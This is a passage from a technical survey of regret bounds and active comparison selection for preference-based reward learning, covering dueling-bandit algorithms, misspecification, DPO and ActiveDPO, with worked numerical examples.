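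Pásztor and colleagues treat the choice of which two responses to compare as a game between a leader and a follower. Their algorithm, MaxMinLCB, computes a lower confidence bound on each response's margin against each plausible opponent. The leader is the response whose lowest bound is highest, and the follower is the opponent that produces that bound. As both players improve, they approach the best response.

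*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* presents an algorithm that works in phases. In each phase, the algorithm compares the most uncertain pairs among the responses that could still be the best. It then updates the fit and drops the responses that can no longer be the best. It chooses a phase's pairs without using that phase's labels, so the choice doesn't depend on their noise. This allows a simpler confidence interval, whose multiplier does not grow with √γ_T. These batches also suit the way developers commission human annotation.

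Ben Yahmed and colleagues choose both responses at once. Their algorithm, GINOP, finds the pair that maximises

r̂(a) + r̂(a′) + ω(a, a′),

where ω(a, a′) is the largest disagreement between any two rewards in the confidence set about the margin between a and a′. Suppose that responses A, B and C have estimated rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and that ω is 0.2 for A and B, 1.0 for A and C, and 0.9 for B and C. The algorithm compares A with C, whose total is 2.5, because C could still turn out to be better than A. Once ω for A and C has dropped to 0.3, and ω for B and C to 0.4, A with B has the highest total, 2.1. When ω for A and B falls below 0.1, the algorithm compares A with itself.

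This rule keeps the regret in each round below ω(a, a′). Replacing either chosen response with the truly best one cannot raise the total, which limits how far the best response's estimated reward can exceed those of a and a′. The confidence set limits how far the true margins can differ from the estimated ones. Ben Yahmed and colleagues add these two limits, and every term cancels except ω(a, a′).

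The table shows how each bound grows, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Ben Yahmed and colleagues report the first two rates, and the last comes from substituting the information gain into their general theorem.

| Method | Regret bound | Sublinear if eigenvalues fall faster than |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | (γ_T T)^(3/4) | 1/j³ |
| Pásztor and colleagues | κ²γ_T√T | 1/j² |
| *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* | √(γ_T T) | 1/j |
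| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | γ_T√T + κγ_T³ | 1/j³ |

The differences are large in practice. Suppose T = 10,000 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, so total regret cannot exceed 20,000. In the earlier example with eigenvalues that fall as 1/j², the information gain was 119, so γ_T√T is 11,900 and √(γ_T T) is about 1,090. With eigenvalues that fall as 1/j^1.24, the information gain was 895. Then γ_T√T is 89,500, which is useless because it exceeds the maximum possible regret, while √(γ_T T) is about 3,000, or 0.3 per round.

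### Removing kappa with a local measure of complexity

The main theorem of Ben Yahmed and colleagues holds for any bounded reward class that contains the true reward, so it does not need a kernel. It replaces the information gain with the covering number and a locally sensitive eluder dimension.

The eluder dimension counts how often a reward function that fits all the earlier comparisons can still be wrong about a new one. The original version, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, works badly for preferences. Suppose a pair's true margin is 10 and a candidate reward function puts it at 9. The two margins predict almost the same choices, so each comparison adds only about 0.00003 to the candidate's expected excess loss. An error of 1 in the margin could therefore count toward the dimension about 30,000 times before the data ruled the candidate out, which makes the dimension grow with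 κ.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues multiply the squared error in the margin by the sigmoid's slope at the true margin. The example's error then counts as 0.00005 instead of 1. At a threshold just below that value, the candidate's accumulated excess loss passes the threshold after two comparisons, so the pair produces no further surprises. The new dimension depends on how many distinct things there are to learn, not on how flat the sigmoid becomes.

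With this dimension, d_σ, their regret bound is

√(4T · log N · d_σ) + κ · log N · d_σ²,

up to logarithmic factors. The 4 is the inverse slope at a margin of zero, the margin when the learner compares the best response with itself. A good learner spends most of its time on pairs of nearly equal quality, where comparisons are most informative, so κ matters only while it is still making large mistakes.

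For a linear reward with d features, the bound becomes 2d√T + κd³. Its first term matches a known lower bound for large T, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is "as statistically efficient as learning from direct reward observation". But this conclusion applies in the limit of many rounds. With d = 10 and κ = 22,000, the second term is 22 million, and the first does not exceed it until T reaches about 10^12, far more rounds than any annotation project could run.

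For kernels, the second term is κγ_T³, which grows more slowly than T only if p is above 3. Even that condition may be too weak, because their proposition bounds the eluder dimension by the information gain at a scale of order 1/T². With T = 10,000 and S = 5, the scale is about 10⁻⁹, and all 10,000 eigenvalues in the 1/j² example are far above it. The information gain then rises from 119 to about 64,000, which is more than the number of comparisons. The general theorem is therefore more convincing for low-dimensional rewards than for the eNTK of a language model.

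In simulations with synthetic reward functions, 2,000 rounds and 30 options, GINOP had lower regret than earlier algorithms for linear, kernel and neural rewards, except that the phased algorithm did about equally well in the kernel case.

### Neural dueling bandits

These kernel algorithms all fit a function in a fixed RKHS. Verma and colleagues instead train a neural network on the comparisons, which is closer to how developers train reward models, and use the kernel only to measure uncertainty. They present their confidence theorem as a guarantee on the quality of a learned reward model.

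In each round, their algorithm trains the network with the Bradley-Terry loss and a penalty on the distance from its initial weights. The first response is the one that the network scores highest. The second maximises

h(a) + ν · σ(a, a₁),

where h is the network's score, a₁ is the first response, and σ is the width for that pair, computed from gradients at the initial weights. The width rewards responses that differ from a₁ in ways that earlier comparisons have not tested. A second version draws each response's margin over a₁ from a normal distribution with standard deviation νσ and picks the highest draw.

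The confidence theorem states that, with high probability, for every pair and every round,

|true margin − network's margin| ≤ νσ + 2ε′.

The first term is the error of the kernel model, and ε′ bounds the linearization error. Written with κ, the regret bound that follows is of order

κ·d̃·√T + B√(λκ·d̃·T),

where d̃ is their effective dimension. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The network is a plain feed-forward one with random initial weights. The proof uses known results on how slowly gradients change near such weights, and they do not apply to a pretrained transformer.
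- Its initial output is zero for every input. Verma and colleagues ensure this by duplicating each input vector and choosing the initial weights to match. For a pretrained model, subtracting the initial reward has the same effect.
- The kernel matrix of all candidates in all rounds has a smallest eigenvalue above some λ₀ > 0. If the same prompt and response appear in two rounds, the matrix has two identical rows and its smallest eigenvalue is zero.
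- Rewards lie between −1 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no response can then beat another more than 88 per cent of the time.
- The network is extremely wide.

Verma and colleagues say the rewards can be bounded without loss of generality, but shrinking the rewards changes the preference probabilities unless the sigmoid changes too. One of their test functions, 10(xᵀθ)², often exceeds the bound.

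The width requirement is the most restrictive. For a network with L layers of width m, the linearization error after t comparisons is at most

ε′ = C · m^(−1/6) · √(log m) · L³ · (t/λ)^(4/3).

Verma and colleagues need it to be of order 1/T. Take C = 1, L = 2, λ = 1 and T = 1,000. Then L³(T/λ)^(4/3) is 80,000, and the error is at most 1/1,000 only if

m^(1/6) ≥ 8 × 10⁷ · √(log m).

Raising both sides to the sixth power gives m ≥ 2.6 × 10^47 · (log m)³, so the width has to exceed 10^47. One of the explicit conditions in their appendix leads to the same number. The required width grows roughly as T^14, so doubling the number of rounds multiplies it by more than 16,000. The constant C would have to be below 10⁻⁷ to bring the required width down to 10,000.

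Such a calculation shows how loose the proof is. A narrower network may still follow its kernel closely, but the theorem provides no evidence that it does. A reward model's developer would have to replace ε′ with a measured linearization error, which covers only the responses they measured it on. Kernel logistic regression on the eNTK has no linearization error.

The experiments do not test the theorem either. The networks had two hidden layers of width 50. Verma and colleagues recomputed the gradients at the current weights throughout training, so the kernel could change with the labels. They penalized the size of the weights instead of the distance from their initial values. They also set ν to 1, whereas the theorem's formula would give about 38 with an effective dimension of 74, B = 10 and 95 per cent confidence. Their algorithms had lower regret than linear ones on two synthetic non-linear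 rewards, which shows that the approach can work but is little evidence for the guarantee.

### Whether the effective dimension stays small

Verma and colleagues assume that d̃ grows more slowly than √T, because their regret bound would not be sublinear otherwise. They compare this to an assumption Bengs and colleagues made for linear rewards, but the linear case is easier because the number of features limits the log-determinant.

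In 2023, Deb and colleagues showed that the effective dimension in the bounds for earlier neural bandit algorithms, which observe rewards directly, can grow linearly with T, in which case the bounds guarantee nothing. The same problem affects comparisons, and Verma and colleagues expect their effective dimension, d̃, to be larger than the earlier ones.

The growth can occur with ordinary inputs. In Bietti and Mairal's result for wide random networks on a sphere, p is at most 2 for every d ≥ 2, so d̃ grows at least as fast as √T. For d = 5, the number of input coordinates in most of Verma and colleagues' experiments, p is 1.25, so d̃ would grow as T^0.8 and the regret bound as T^1.3.

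One defence is that real inputs are not evenly spread. If responses vary in only a few ways that affect the kernel, the eigenvalues could fall much faster than they do on a sphere. A developer can check this by computing d̃ on a growing sample of response pairs. The exponents measured on GPT-Neo are not encouraging, although they come from single texts instead of pairs.

Another answer is to change the algorithm. Deb and colleagues replaced the kernel confidence set with online regression, and their regret bounds do not contain the effective dimension. For kernel methods, the phased algorithm's bound of √(γ_T T) is sublinear for every p above 1, so it is still sublinear, though barely, at the slow decay measured on GPT-Neo. Ten times as many comparisons would lower the bound on average regret by 20 per cent if p = 1.24 and by 2 per cent if p = 1.02.

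## When the true reward lies outside the kernel's reach

The regret bounds for kernel methods all assume that the tangent reward class contains the true reward. This assumption can hold without lazy training, and lazy training can hold without it. The linearization error is the gap between the fine-tuned network and its first-order expansion, while the misspecification error is the gap between the true reward and the best function in the reward class.

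### Two errors that occur separately

The earlier network f(x) = a·b·x, with both weights starting at 0.1, can have a large linearization error and no misspecification error. Suppose the true reward is 1.01x. Fine-tuning raises both weights to about 1.005, which gives the network the correct slope of 1.01. The first-order expansion around the initial weights, evaluated at the new weights, has a slope of only 0.19. But the true reward differs from the initial network by x, which has a norm of 7.1 under the initial kernel. A ball of radius 8 around the initial network therefore contains the true reward, and kernel regression on the initial gradients keeps its full guarantee.

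A scalar head on a frozen language model can have the opposite problem. Suppose the hidden vector has one coordinate h, which is −1 for short responses, 0 for medium ones and 1 for long ones, and people like medium responses best, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The learned reward w·h is linear in the head's weight w, so there is no linearization error. But it is also linear in h, so it cannot peak at medium length. The closest function in the class is flat and, even after the best constant shift, is wrong by 0.5 at every length. If the data compare each pair of lengths equally often, training leaves w at zero. The model then predicts that people choose a medium response over a short one half the time, when they actually do so 73 per cent of the time.

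A fine-tuned network's distance from the true reward is at most the sum of the linearization error, the misspecification error and the estimation error (the gap between the linearized model and the best function in the tangent class). This bound can be much larger than the actual distance, because a network that learns features may move outside the tangent class toward the true reward, as the network with two weights does.

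The misspecification error depends on the norm radius B. In the example with 10,000 comparisons and eigenvalues that fall as 1/j², a reward difference along the hundredth eigenvector needed B = 128. With B = 10, functions in the ball can reproduce only 8 per cent of that difference, so at least one margin is wrong by 0.92 or more. Bogunovic and Krause (2021) point out in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* that some kernels can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes if B is large enough, but that a larger B also widens the confidence set.

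### The cost of a small uniform error

Bogunovic and Krause assume that some function in the ball is within ε of the true reward at every input. The learner in effect observes that function plus noise and a distortion between −ε and ε that is fixed for each input. Averaging repeated observations of the same response reduces the noise but not the distortion.

Their regret bound follows from how far the distortion can shift a kernel regression. After t observations, the distortions form a vector of length at most ε√t. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the estimate at input a shifts by at most

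ε · √(t/λ) · σ_t(a),

where λ is the penalty and σ_t(a) is the kernel's remaining uncertainty about a. For inputs that the learner chooses, this uncertainty averages at most about √(γ_T/T) over T rounds, up to a constant. Multiplying by ε√T gives ε√γ_T per round. The whole regret bound is of order

B√(γ_T T) + γ_T√T + εT√γ_T.

The first two terms are the usual regret from learning when the class contains the true reward. With ε = 0.02 and an information gain of γ_T = 100, the last term is about 0.2 per round, or 0.7 with the constant from the proof at λ = 1.

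More data does not remove this loss. If γ_T stayed at 100, the misspecification term would exceed γ_T√T after about γ_T/ε² = 250,000 rounds, ignoring constants. In practice γ_T grows, so the bound on the loss per round rises. For eigenvalues that fall as 1/j^1.24, the information gain γ_T was 895 at T = 10,000. The misspecification term is then 0.6 per round, and running ten times as many rounds would multiply this per-round term by about 2.5.

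A learner that knows ε can easily achieve this bound by widening every confidence interval by the possible shift. If ε is unknown, the standard optimistic algorithm may stop trying the best response while still uncertain about it, and the proof no longer holds. Bogunovic and Krause therefore use a phased algorithm that always samples the most uncertain remaining response. It may discard the best response, but it keeps one whose reward is lower by at most a constant times ε√γ_T. Its regret bound is the same as when ε is known, up to logarithmic factors.

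The phased algorithm needs a fixed set of options, but a reward model usually gets new responses with each prompt. For changing sets, Bogunovic and Krause run several copies of the optimistic algorithm, each with a different guess of ε, and drop any copy whose rewards fall too far short. This works if the sets of options are drawn independently from one distribution.

They prove these results for noisy numerical rewards, but a similar calculation applies to comparisons. An error of ε in each reward can change a margin by up to 2ε and a preference probability by up to ε/2. For margins near zero, this shifts the Bradley-Terry fit by at most about ε√t times the width, so regret of the same order is plausible. A proof would also have to cover large margins and the choice of pairs. The general theory of Ben Yahmed and colleagues does not provide one, because it assumes that the class contains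 the true reward exactly.

An error of this size would also be hard to detect. With ε = 0.02, preference probabilities change by at most 0.01, which adds at most about 0.0002 per comparison to the average log-ratio used to build a likelihood-ratio confidence set. At 95 per cent confidence, it would typically take at least 15,000 comparisons for the set to become empty and reveal the error.

### Why the dimension multiplies the error

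Bogunovic and Krause's lower bound does not rule out a better algorithm that loses only ε per round. In their example, the true reward is ε at a single point and zero everywhere else. A learner with a continuous range of options will almost surely never try that point, so it loses ε every round.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a stronger lower bound for linear features in tasks with H successive decisions. Even if d features predict the value of every decision to within an error of order √(H/d), a learner may need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with H. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, adapted the argument to single decisions.

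Their construction starts from the fact that a space of d dimensions has room for far more than d nearly perpendicular directions. One can choose k feature vectors of length 1 such that the inner product of any two is at most

c = √(8 log k/(d − 1)).

Now suppose one secretly chosen response a* has a reward of ε/c and all others have a reward of zero. The linear function (ε/c)⟨a*, a⟩ is exact at a* and wrong by at most ε elsewhere, so the features approximate the reward to within ε. But until the learner tries a*, it can't tell from its observations which untried response is a*. It therefore loses ε/c per round for about k/2 rounds on average, if it plays that long.

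With d = 1,024 and k = 10,000, the loss is 3.7ε per round for about 5,000 rounds. With d = 18,400, the number of directions in the earlier LoRA example, the loss is 15.8ε per round, or 0.32 for ε = 0.02. The approximating function has a norm of only ε/c, so including it would not require a larger norm radius.

For linear features, γ_T is of order d log T, so this lower bound matches the εT√γ_T term up to logarithmic factors. *Near-optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* (2021) proves a lower bound with the same ε√d factor for tasks with a sequence of decisions.

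Accepting a larger loss greatly reduces the number of trials needed. Lattimore and colleagues show that, even without noise, finding a response within 2ε of the best can take about 4 × 10^13 trials when d = 1,024, while about 7,900 well-chosen trials are enough to get within 93ε. But if ε = 0.02, 93ε is about 1.85, which is almost the whole range of rewards between −1 and 1.

These lower bounds are worst cases that require many more options than dimensions, and features that are nearly perpendicular. Random features are often nearly perpendicular, and Du and colleagues argue that almost all feature extractors allow a hard task of their kind. But the hard task also requires a reward that singles out one response in a way that cannot be predicted from the features. The lower bounds show that no guarantee based only on ε and d can avoid the factor of √d, up to logarithms, but they do not show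 that human preferences cause a loss this large.

Lattimore and colleagues also give a two-dimensional example in which the standard optimistic algorithm fails. The true weights are (0.5, −0.5), and the learner at first sees only inputs with features (0.02, 0) and (0, 0.02). Their linear rewards are 0.01 and −0.01. Errors of 0.02 can turn these into −0.01 and 0.01, so the learner eventually estimates the weights as about (−0.5, 0.5). It then repeatedly chooses between features (2, 1), with a true reward of 0.5, and (0, 0), with a reward of zero. It estimates the better option at −0.5, never tries it, and loses 0.5 per round. A reward model could fail in a similar way if developers trained it on pairs of very similar responses and then used it to compare very different ones.

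### Uniform error and average error

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average accuracy on held-out comparisons. The kernel bounds, however, require a good approximation to the true reward at every response the learner might choose, because a learner that seeks the highest score tends to choose responses whose scores are too high.

Suppose a reward model is exactly right on 9,999 of 10,000 equally likely responses and overestimates the remaining one by 5, which ranks it first. The root-mean-square error is only 0.05, and a random test comparison involves the overestimated response about once in 5,000 times, so the model looks almost perfect. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 random responses returns the overestimated one 0.16 per cent of the time. With 10,000 random responses, this rises to 63 per cent, and an exhaustive search always finds it.

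If the error only matters on a fixed distribution, the factor of √d disappears. Lattimore and colleagues compare their lower bound with ordinary least squares, where n training examples and the test examples come from the same distribution. Under standard conditions, the average squared error is then of order

d/n + ε².

With enough data, the root-mean-square error is therefore of order ε in any dimension. Du and colleagues likewise note that their hard tasks become learnable from a moderate number of examples if the data distribution is fixed. They interpret the difficulty as a distribution mismatch, in which the learner lacks information about where its predictions need to be accurate.

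A low average error on the test data can also be enough if the responses the model is used on are distributed similarly to that data. Suppose a selection method makes no response more than C times as likely as it was in the test distribution. The average squared error on the selected responses is then at most C times the average on the test data, so the root-mean-square error grows by a factor of at most √C. Picking the best of n responses gives C = n. In the example, the bound on the root-mean-square error is 0.2 for the best of 16 and 5 for the best of 10,000.

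Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from the comparison data. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the usual KL-penalized objective can have a C as large as e^20, or about 500 million, which makes √C about 22,000. Good average accuracy then guarantees almost nothing about the trained policy's responses. The problem is much smaller for a developer who only ranks responses similar to those in the comparisons.

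### DPO outside its tangent space

Misspecification can do harm even with unlimited data and no search for high scores, as *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the implicit reward can express any reward, up to a shift for each prompt, but their result assumes a policy that can assign any probabilities to responses. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. To first order, its implicit rewards form the span of the gradients of log π at the starting weights, which is the tangent reward class with no limit on B. Even when this expansion is accurate, the true reward may lie outside the span.

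With unlimited data, DPO chooses the implicit reward that minimises

Σ n(a, a′) · KL(true preference probability, predicted probability),

where n(a, a′) is the number of comparisons between two responses and the sum runs over all pairs. If the class contains the true reward, every term can be zero at once and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the counts decide which errors DPO accepts.

The paper's example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Its implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a constant, so the margins have no linearization error. The table shows the results of minimising the DPO loss with β = 10 for different mixtures of comparisons.

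| Comparisons in the data | Implicit rewards of responses 1, 2, 3 | Average true reward (1.000 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all 1 against 3 | 1, −1, 0 | 0.968 |
| Almost all 1 against 2 | −0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.017 |
| Almost all 2 against 3 | −2, 2, 0 | 1.073 |
| Equal numbers of each | −0.43, 0.43, 0 | 1.015 |

In the first row, people correctly prefer response 1 to response 3, and DPO raises θ to fit that preference. Raising θ also gives response 2, the best response, the lowest reward, so the policy becomes worse than the starting policy. Poor coverage does not cause this, since the starting policy gives every response a probability of one third.

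Reinforcement learning with the true reward and the same penalty would choose θ ≈ −0.05, giving implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0. The last two rows also move θ in the right direction, but by a different amount. To first order, the reinforcement learning optimum depends only on the part of the reward that affects the policy gradient. AuxDPO, the paper's alternative to DPO, therefore adds a free number to the reward of each training response and penalises combinations of these numbers that would affect the policy gradient.

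In the example, these numbers can raise the rewards of responses 1 and 2 by the same amount and the reward of response 3 by any amount. The combined rewards can then match the true ones exactly, but only if βθ = −0.5. The mixture of comparisons no longer affects the answer, as long as it includes enough of each kind.

In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B trained on general preference data, accuracy on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test rose from 25.4 per cent to 27.1 with DPO and 39.3 with AuxDPO. When the model was trained on some of the test's questions and evaluated on the rest, accuracy reached 46.6 per cent with DPO and 52.0 with AuxDPO. These gains are encouraging, but they do not measure how much misspecification there was. AuxDPO's extra variables could also help in other ways, for instance by absorbing noisy labels, and the theory is exact only in the limit of large β.

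A separate reward model avoids this failure only if its own class contains the true reward. The scalar head on response length has the same weakness as DPO. If almost all its comparisons are between medium and short responses, it learns w = 1 and ranks long responses highest, even though people don't prefer them to short ones.

### When no reward function fits

A larger kernel or norm radius cannot help if preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko et al., 2024) describes a population with three types of people and three responses. One type always prefers response 2 to response 1, another always prefers 1 to 3, and the last always prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent within the other two pairs. If the types are equally common, 2 beats 1, 1 beats 3 and 3 beats 2, each with probability two thirds.

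Under the Bradley-Terry model, each of these probabilities requires a reward margin of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. But the margins around a cycle must sum to zero, so for every reward function, at least one margin is off by 0.69 or more. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, even though nobody in the population is indifferent among all three.

Munos and colleagues also show that when the Bradley-Terry model fails, the fitted reward can depend on which policy generated the responses. They instead train a model that takes both responses as input and predicts the preference directly. This model can represent cyclic preferences, but when preferences cycle, there may be no single best response. They therefore look for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time over those of any other policy. Such a policy may have to mix several responses.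 The regret bounds for kernel methods do not apply to this goal, because those bounds measure loss against the response with the highest reward.

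## Choosing comparisons with the gradients of a language model

A kernel's uncertainty estimates can be useful even when its guarantees fail. Human annotation is expensive, so developers want to pay for the comparisons from which a model will learn the most. They only need to rank candidate comparisons by usefulness, which is a much weaker requirement than having a valid confidence set. *ActiveDPO* ranks them using the gradients of the language model being trained.

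### How ActiveDPO fills a batch

Each round of the method has six steps:

1. The current model writes several responses to each prompt in a large sample.
2. The developer computes the gradient of the implicit reward for each response, with respect to the LoRA weights only.
3. A random projection shortens each gradient to 8,192 coordinates, and the developer rescales it to length 1.
4. For each pair of responses to one prompt, the developer subtracts one gradient from the other to get the feature difference z.
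5. The pair with the highest score √(zᵀV⁻¹z) joins the batch, where V is the sum of zzᵀ over all pairs chosen so far. The developer adds the new pair to V and repeats this step until the batch is full.
6. Annotators label the batch, and the developer trains the model on it with DPO.

The score has the same form as the width of the confidence ellipsoid, except that V leaves out the slope of the sigmoid, so the score does not count a comparison with an obvious answer as less informative than a close one. V also needs an added multiple of the identity matrix, which appears in the proof but not in the main formula. Without it, V has no inverse until the chosen pairs span all 8,192 coordinates.

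A small example shows why V changes within a batch. Suppose V starts as the identity and the pool contains three pairs, whose gradients are not rescaled.

| Pair | z | Score at first | Score after choosing pair 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 0.89 |
| 2 | (1.9, 0.1) | 1.90 | 0.86 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A developer who scored the pairs once and took the top two would collect almost the same comparison twice. If the developer instead updates the scores after choosing the first pair, pair 3 comes second.

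If the pool and the kernel stay fixed, this rule has a guarantee. Scores never rise, so after T choices no remaining pair can score higher than any chosen pair did when the developer chose it. The log-determinant of the chosen pairs limits the sum of their squared scores. If V starts as the identity and no z is longer than 1, every remaining score is at most

√(log-determinant / (T ln 2)).

With 10,000 comparisons and the log-determinants from the earlier example, this limit is 0.19 for eigenvalues that fall as 1/j², 0.51 for those that fall as 1/j^1.24, and 1 for equal eigenvalues. The scores start at 1 or less, so the limit does not guarantee any progress for equal eigenvalues. *ActiveDPO* changes both the pool and the gradients in every round, so the argument motivates the method but does not apply to it.

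The random projection is one of the safer approximations. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a LoRA gradient has 70 to 140 million entries, or 1 to 2 per cent of the number of weights. Projecting two unit-norm gradients down to 8,192 coordinates typically changes their inner product by only about 0.01. In the experiments, using fewer coordinates gave worse results, and using more gave no further improvement.

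### Results with 50 labels per round

The experiments tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summarizing Reddit posts (the TLDR dataset) and answering questions at length (WebGPT). In each round, the model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. Each selection method chose 50 pairs for labelling. The model then trained on the labels for four epochs.

The three baselines were random selection of pairs, APO and APLP. APO has a guarantee for rewards that are linear in fixed features. APLP is a heuristic that prefers pairs whose estimated rewards differ most.

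In place of annotators, public reward models trained on human preferences labelled the chosen pairs. They also scored the trained model's responses to 100 prompts. The results therefore show how quickly each method adapts a model to a reward model's scores, which may differ from people's preferences.

*ActiveDPO* reports its results as curves, with higher average rewards than the baselines across models and datasets. In one setting, however, the methods were about equal by the last round. The paper attributes this to the model's size, because it finds that the choice of comparisons matters less for larger models. This is a concern for developers whose models have far more than 7 billion parameters. APLP did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama-2. Large estimated differences can reveal confident mistakes early in training, but later they mostly pick out pairs that the model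 already ranks correctly.

It is hard to attribute *ActiveDPO*'s advantage to the gradients, for two reasons. First, APO kept its original responses while *ActiveDPO* trained on new ones, so part of the gap between them may come from better responses. Second, choosing varied comparisons might help with almost any reasonable measure of similarity, and no baseline tested this by applying the same score to something simpler, such as the model's hidden vectors.

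The researchers also argue that the best data depend on the model, which would favour using the model's own gradients. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two separate sets of examples, then trained each version on each of three sets of comparisons. One set gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. This is weak evidence by itself, because random rankings would produce such a reversal for some set half the time.

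### What normalization does to the bound

Rescaling the gradients to length 1 consistently improved results for Gemma-2B on WebGPT. It made little difference on TLDR, perhaps because the responses there vary less in length.

*ActiveDPO* gives two conflicting reasons for this step. It says in one place that longer responses have shorter gradients, and in another that they have longer ones. The first can be true of the average of the tokens' log-probabilities, and the second of their sum. Suppose that one response has four times as many tokens as another, and that the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities are equally long and perpendicular to one another. The longer response's gradient is then twice as long for the sum and half as long for the average. DPO's implicit reward uses the sum, so without normalization the score would tend to favour long responses.

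After normalization, the score also no longer corresponds to the error bound. For example, if two responses have gradients (10, 0) and (1, 0), their difference is (9, 0), so a weight change of (0.1, 0) changes their margin by 0.9. Normalization makes both gradients (1, 0), so their difference is zero and the pair gets a score of zero, as if there were nothing to learn about it.

Normalization replaces the kernel k(a, b) with the cosine similarity k(a, b)/√(k(a, a)k(b, b)). A developer could recover a valid width by running kernel logistic regression with this new kernel, if the true reward has a small enough norm under it. But DPO still updates the model along the original gradients, so the new kernel does not describe the trained model.

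Normalizing the gradients would barely affect the proof. The proof covers very wide, fully connected networks whose inputs all have length 1. The initial gradients in such a network all have nearly the same length, so rescaling them changes only the units. Normalization matters in language models because their gradients vary in length, a case the proof doesn't cover.

### From wide networks to transformers

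The formal claim in *ActiveDPO* extends the neural dueling-bandit theorem of Verma and colleagues. It again limits the error in any reward margin to νσ + ε, under the same assumptions. The addition is a lemma that replaces the gradients at the initial weights with those at the current weights. For a network of width m with L layers, after t comparisons, this changes the computed width by at most

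C · λ^(−5/6) · t^(4/3) · m^(−1/6) · √(log m) · L^(9/2).

The lemma therefore covers recomputed gradients only where recomputing them makes almost no difference. If a language model's gradients change during training, the method has the same problem with confidence sets as any recomputed kernel. The theorem also assumes training with a penalty on distance from the initial weights, but the experiments use the ordinary DPO loss and adjust β instead.

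In an appendix, the researchers argue that the conclusion should extend to transformers. The argument depends on two results. The first is that the kernel stays constant during training, and the researchers cite a proof of this for transformers. The second is that the trained network's predictions converge to a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) with that kernel. They acknowledge that nobody has proved this second result, which they call the main theoretical gap, and they cite experiments by Malladi and colleagues to support it.

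The cited theory covers random initial weights, not pretrained ones, and Malladi and colleagues found kernel behaviour on only some of their classification tasks. The proof also leaves out the softmax in DPO's implicit reward. The appendix cites evidence that transformers can imitate bandit algorithms when given past rounds as input, but that evidence is about what a transformer can compute, not whether its gradients stay fixed during fine-tuning.

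### Guarantees tested on synthetic rewards

*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method, Neural-ADB, which keeps the gradients at their initial values, as the original theorem requires. It first chooses the prompt with the most uncertain pair of responses, then picks the two responses in the same way as the earlier neural dueling bandit. It again assumes a bounded reward with a limited norm under the kernel of a very wide network.

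The final policy's largest loss on any prompt is supposed to shrink as √(d̃/T), where d̃ is the effective dimension, but the theorem behind this guarantee does not hold as stated. It assumes an upper limit on how much the feature differences vary, whereas uncertainty shrinks everywhere only if they vary by some minimum amount in every direction. A learner that compared the same pair forever could satisfy the assumption and never learn anything about a pair whose feature difference is perpendicular to that of the first.

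Requiring that minimum would repair the theorem but make it weak for large networks. If no z is longer than 1 and the network has p parameters, the variation in the least-covered direction is at most 1/p. The theorem's limit on the width then falls below its starting value only after more than p comparisons. For the small network in the experiments, p is 3,550.

Verma and colleagues ran those experiments on three synthetic reward functions, with 20 input coordinates and 10 options per round, and again fixed the confidence multiplier at 1. Neural-ADB had the lowest worst-case loss on two of the functions and the lowest average loss on all three. They leave language models to future work.

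In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) estimate each response's Borda value, the probability that it beats a randomly chosen response to the same prompt, instead of using logistic regression. If the other response is actually chosen at random, each label is a noisy observation of this probability, so ordinary kernel regression and its confidence intervals apply. The response with the highest reward also has the highest Borda value.

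They assume that both the reward and the Borda function have an RKHS norm of at most a known B. After T comparisons, the largest loss on any prompt is then of order

L₁ · (B + γ_T)/√T,

where L₁ converts differences in Borda value into differences in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, κ is a safe value for L₁, so the cost of a flat sigmoid remains. The papers on *ActiveDPO* and Neural-ADB both describe this work as assuming a linear reward. In fact the reward only has to be linear in the kernel's features.

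Assuming a bound on the Borda function's norm is an additional requirement, which Mehta and colleagues tested on random reward functions. The Borda function had a smaller norm than the reward function in at least 89 per cent of cases when the reward depended on a prompt, but in only 16 per cent when there was no prompt and the response was one-dimensional. In a simulation with one-dimensional prompts and responses, their method had the lowest median and maximum regret after 500 comparisons.

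For language models, however, they replaced the kernel with dropout. They ran the model several times with different random units switched off and used the spread of its log-probabilities as the uncertainty. In the version for existing datasets, they added up the standard deviations of a response's tokens to get its interval. This sum is correct if the errors of all tokens rise and fall together, but if the errors are independent, it makes the interval for a 200-token response about 14 times too wide.

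Mehta and colleagues tested the approach with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B on four datasets, in runs that the kernel theorem does not cover. GPT-4o-mini labelled the comparisons and GPT-4o judged the results. Late in training, their selection method usually gave higher win rates than random selection, with a largest gain of over 13 per cent, but they describe the results as noisy. On trivia questions, the method also made models somewhat more likely to abstain when their answer would have been wrong.

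### A Gaussian around the trained weights

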